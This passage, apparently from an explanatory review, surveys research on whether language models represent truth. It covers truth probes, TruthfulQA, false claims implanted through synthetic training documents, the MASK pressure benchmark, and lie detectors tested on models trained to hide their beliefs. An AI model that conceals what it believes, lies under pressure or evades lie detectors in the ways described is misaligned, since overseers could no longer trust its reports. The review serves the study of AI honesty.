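The first four probes, from earlier work, had partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The researchers trained the fifth on data that separated truth from instruction-following. Its success suggests that the model keeps some representation of the correct answer even while playing a character who denies that answer. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that playing a character also partly shifts a model's internal representation of truth. *Linear representations in language models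 can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as not factual by the end.

### Claims that most people get wrong

The medieval physician's beliefs were once widespread, but today's text mostly contradicts them. Von Klinski and colleagues also kept only the questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. Their probe might therefore detect what is true, what today's experts say, or what the assistant would normally answer, because all three agree on these questions.

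To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need claims on which the truth differs from common opinion. The best-known collection is TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions mostly concern common misconceptions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original study found that larger models tended to be less truthful, as we would expect if they were getting better at imitating people. But Joshi and colleagues cite follow-up work from 2022 in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with professional fact-checkers rose from near chance to as much as 80% in larger versions of Google's PaLM-2. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) suggests that models also accept fewer popular myths about psychology than people do.

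These results count against the idea that models just repeat the majority view. But experts have refuted these misconceptions in print, so a model could do well by imitating the experts. It could even learn which sources to imitate. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models trained on conflicting news sources learned to give the answers of whichever source more often matched other evidence in their training data. A model can track the truth this way, but only if some source is right.

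*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents that presented false claims as true. Standard truth probes then classified most of these claims as true, but not the most egregious ones. More demanding probes could still distinguish all but the most plausible claims from real facts. Probe results therefore depend partly on which claims the training documents present as true. But a false claim is harder to implant if it conflicts with more of what the model has already learned, which supports the argument that truth benefits from coherence.

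The hardest test would use claims that nearly all writers, including experts, get wrong but that other information in the training text contradicts. A model would need only the mistaken belief to predict what those writers say about the claim, but it might need the truth to predict the other information. A large model could represent both, and the more of the other information depends on the truth, the more a simplicity bias would favor representing the truth separately from the mistaken belief.

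### What a model represents and what it states

A model can represent the truth and still output something false. With the same weights, the model trained on 100 unreliable experts was right over 80% of the time when it gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% of the time when it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities.

Further training can also change which answers a model gives without teaching it the relevant facts. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 2023 chat model, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers, the proportion fell to 10%. On a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the proportion only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

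Researchers therefore try to measure accuracy and honesty separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first asks a model factual questions without pressure and then checks whether it gives the same answers under pressure. Larger models answered the first questions more consistently, which makes it more reasonable to speak of them as having beliefs. But a human simulator could also give very consistent answers.

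Looking inside the model does not yet solve this problem. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide what they believed. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie. A detector that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) adds that a truth probe may measure what the model believes, which can be false.
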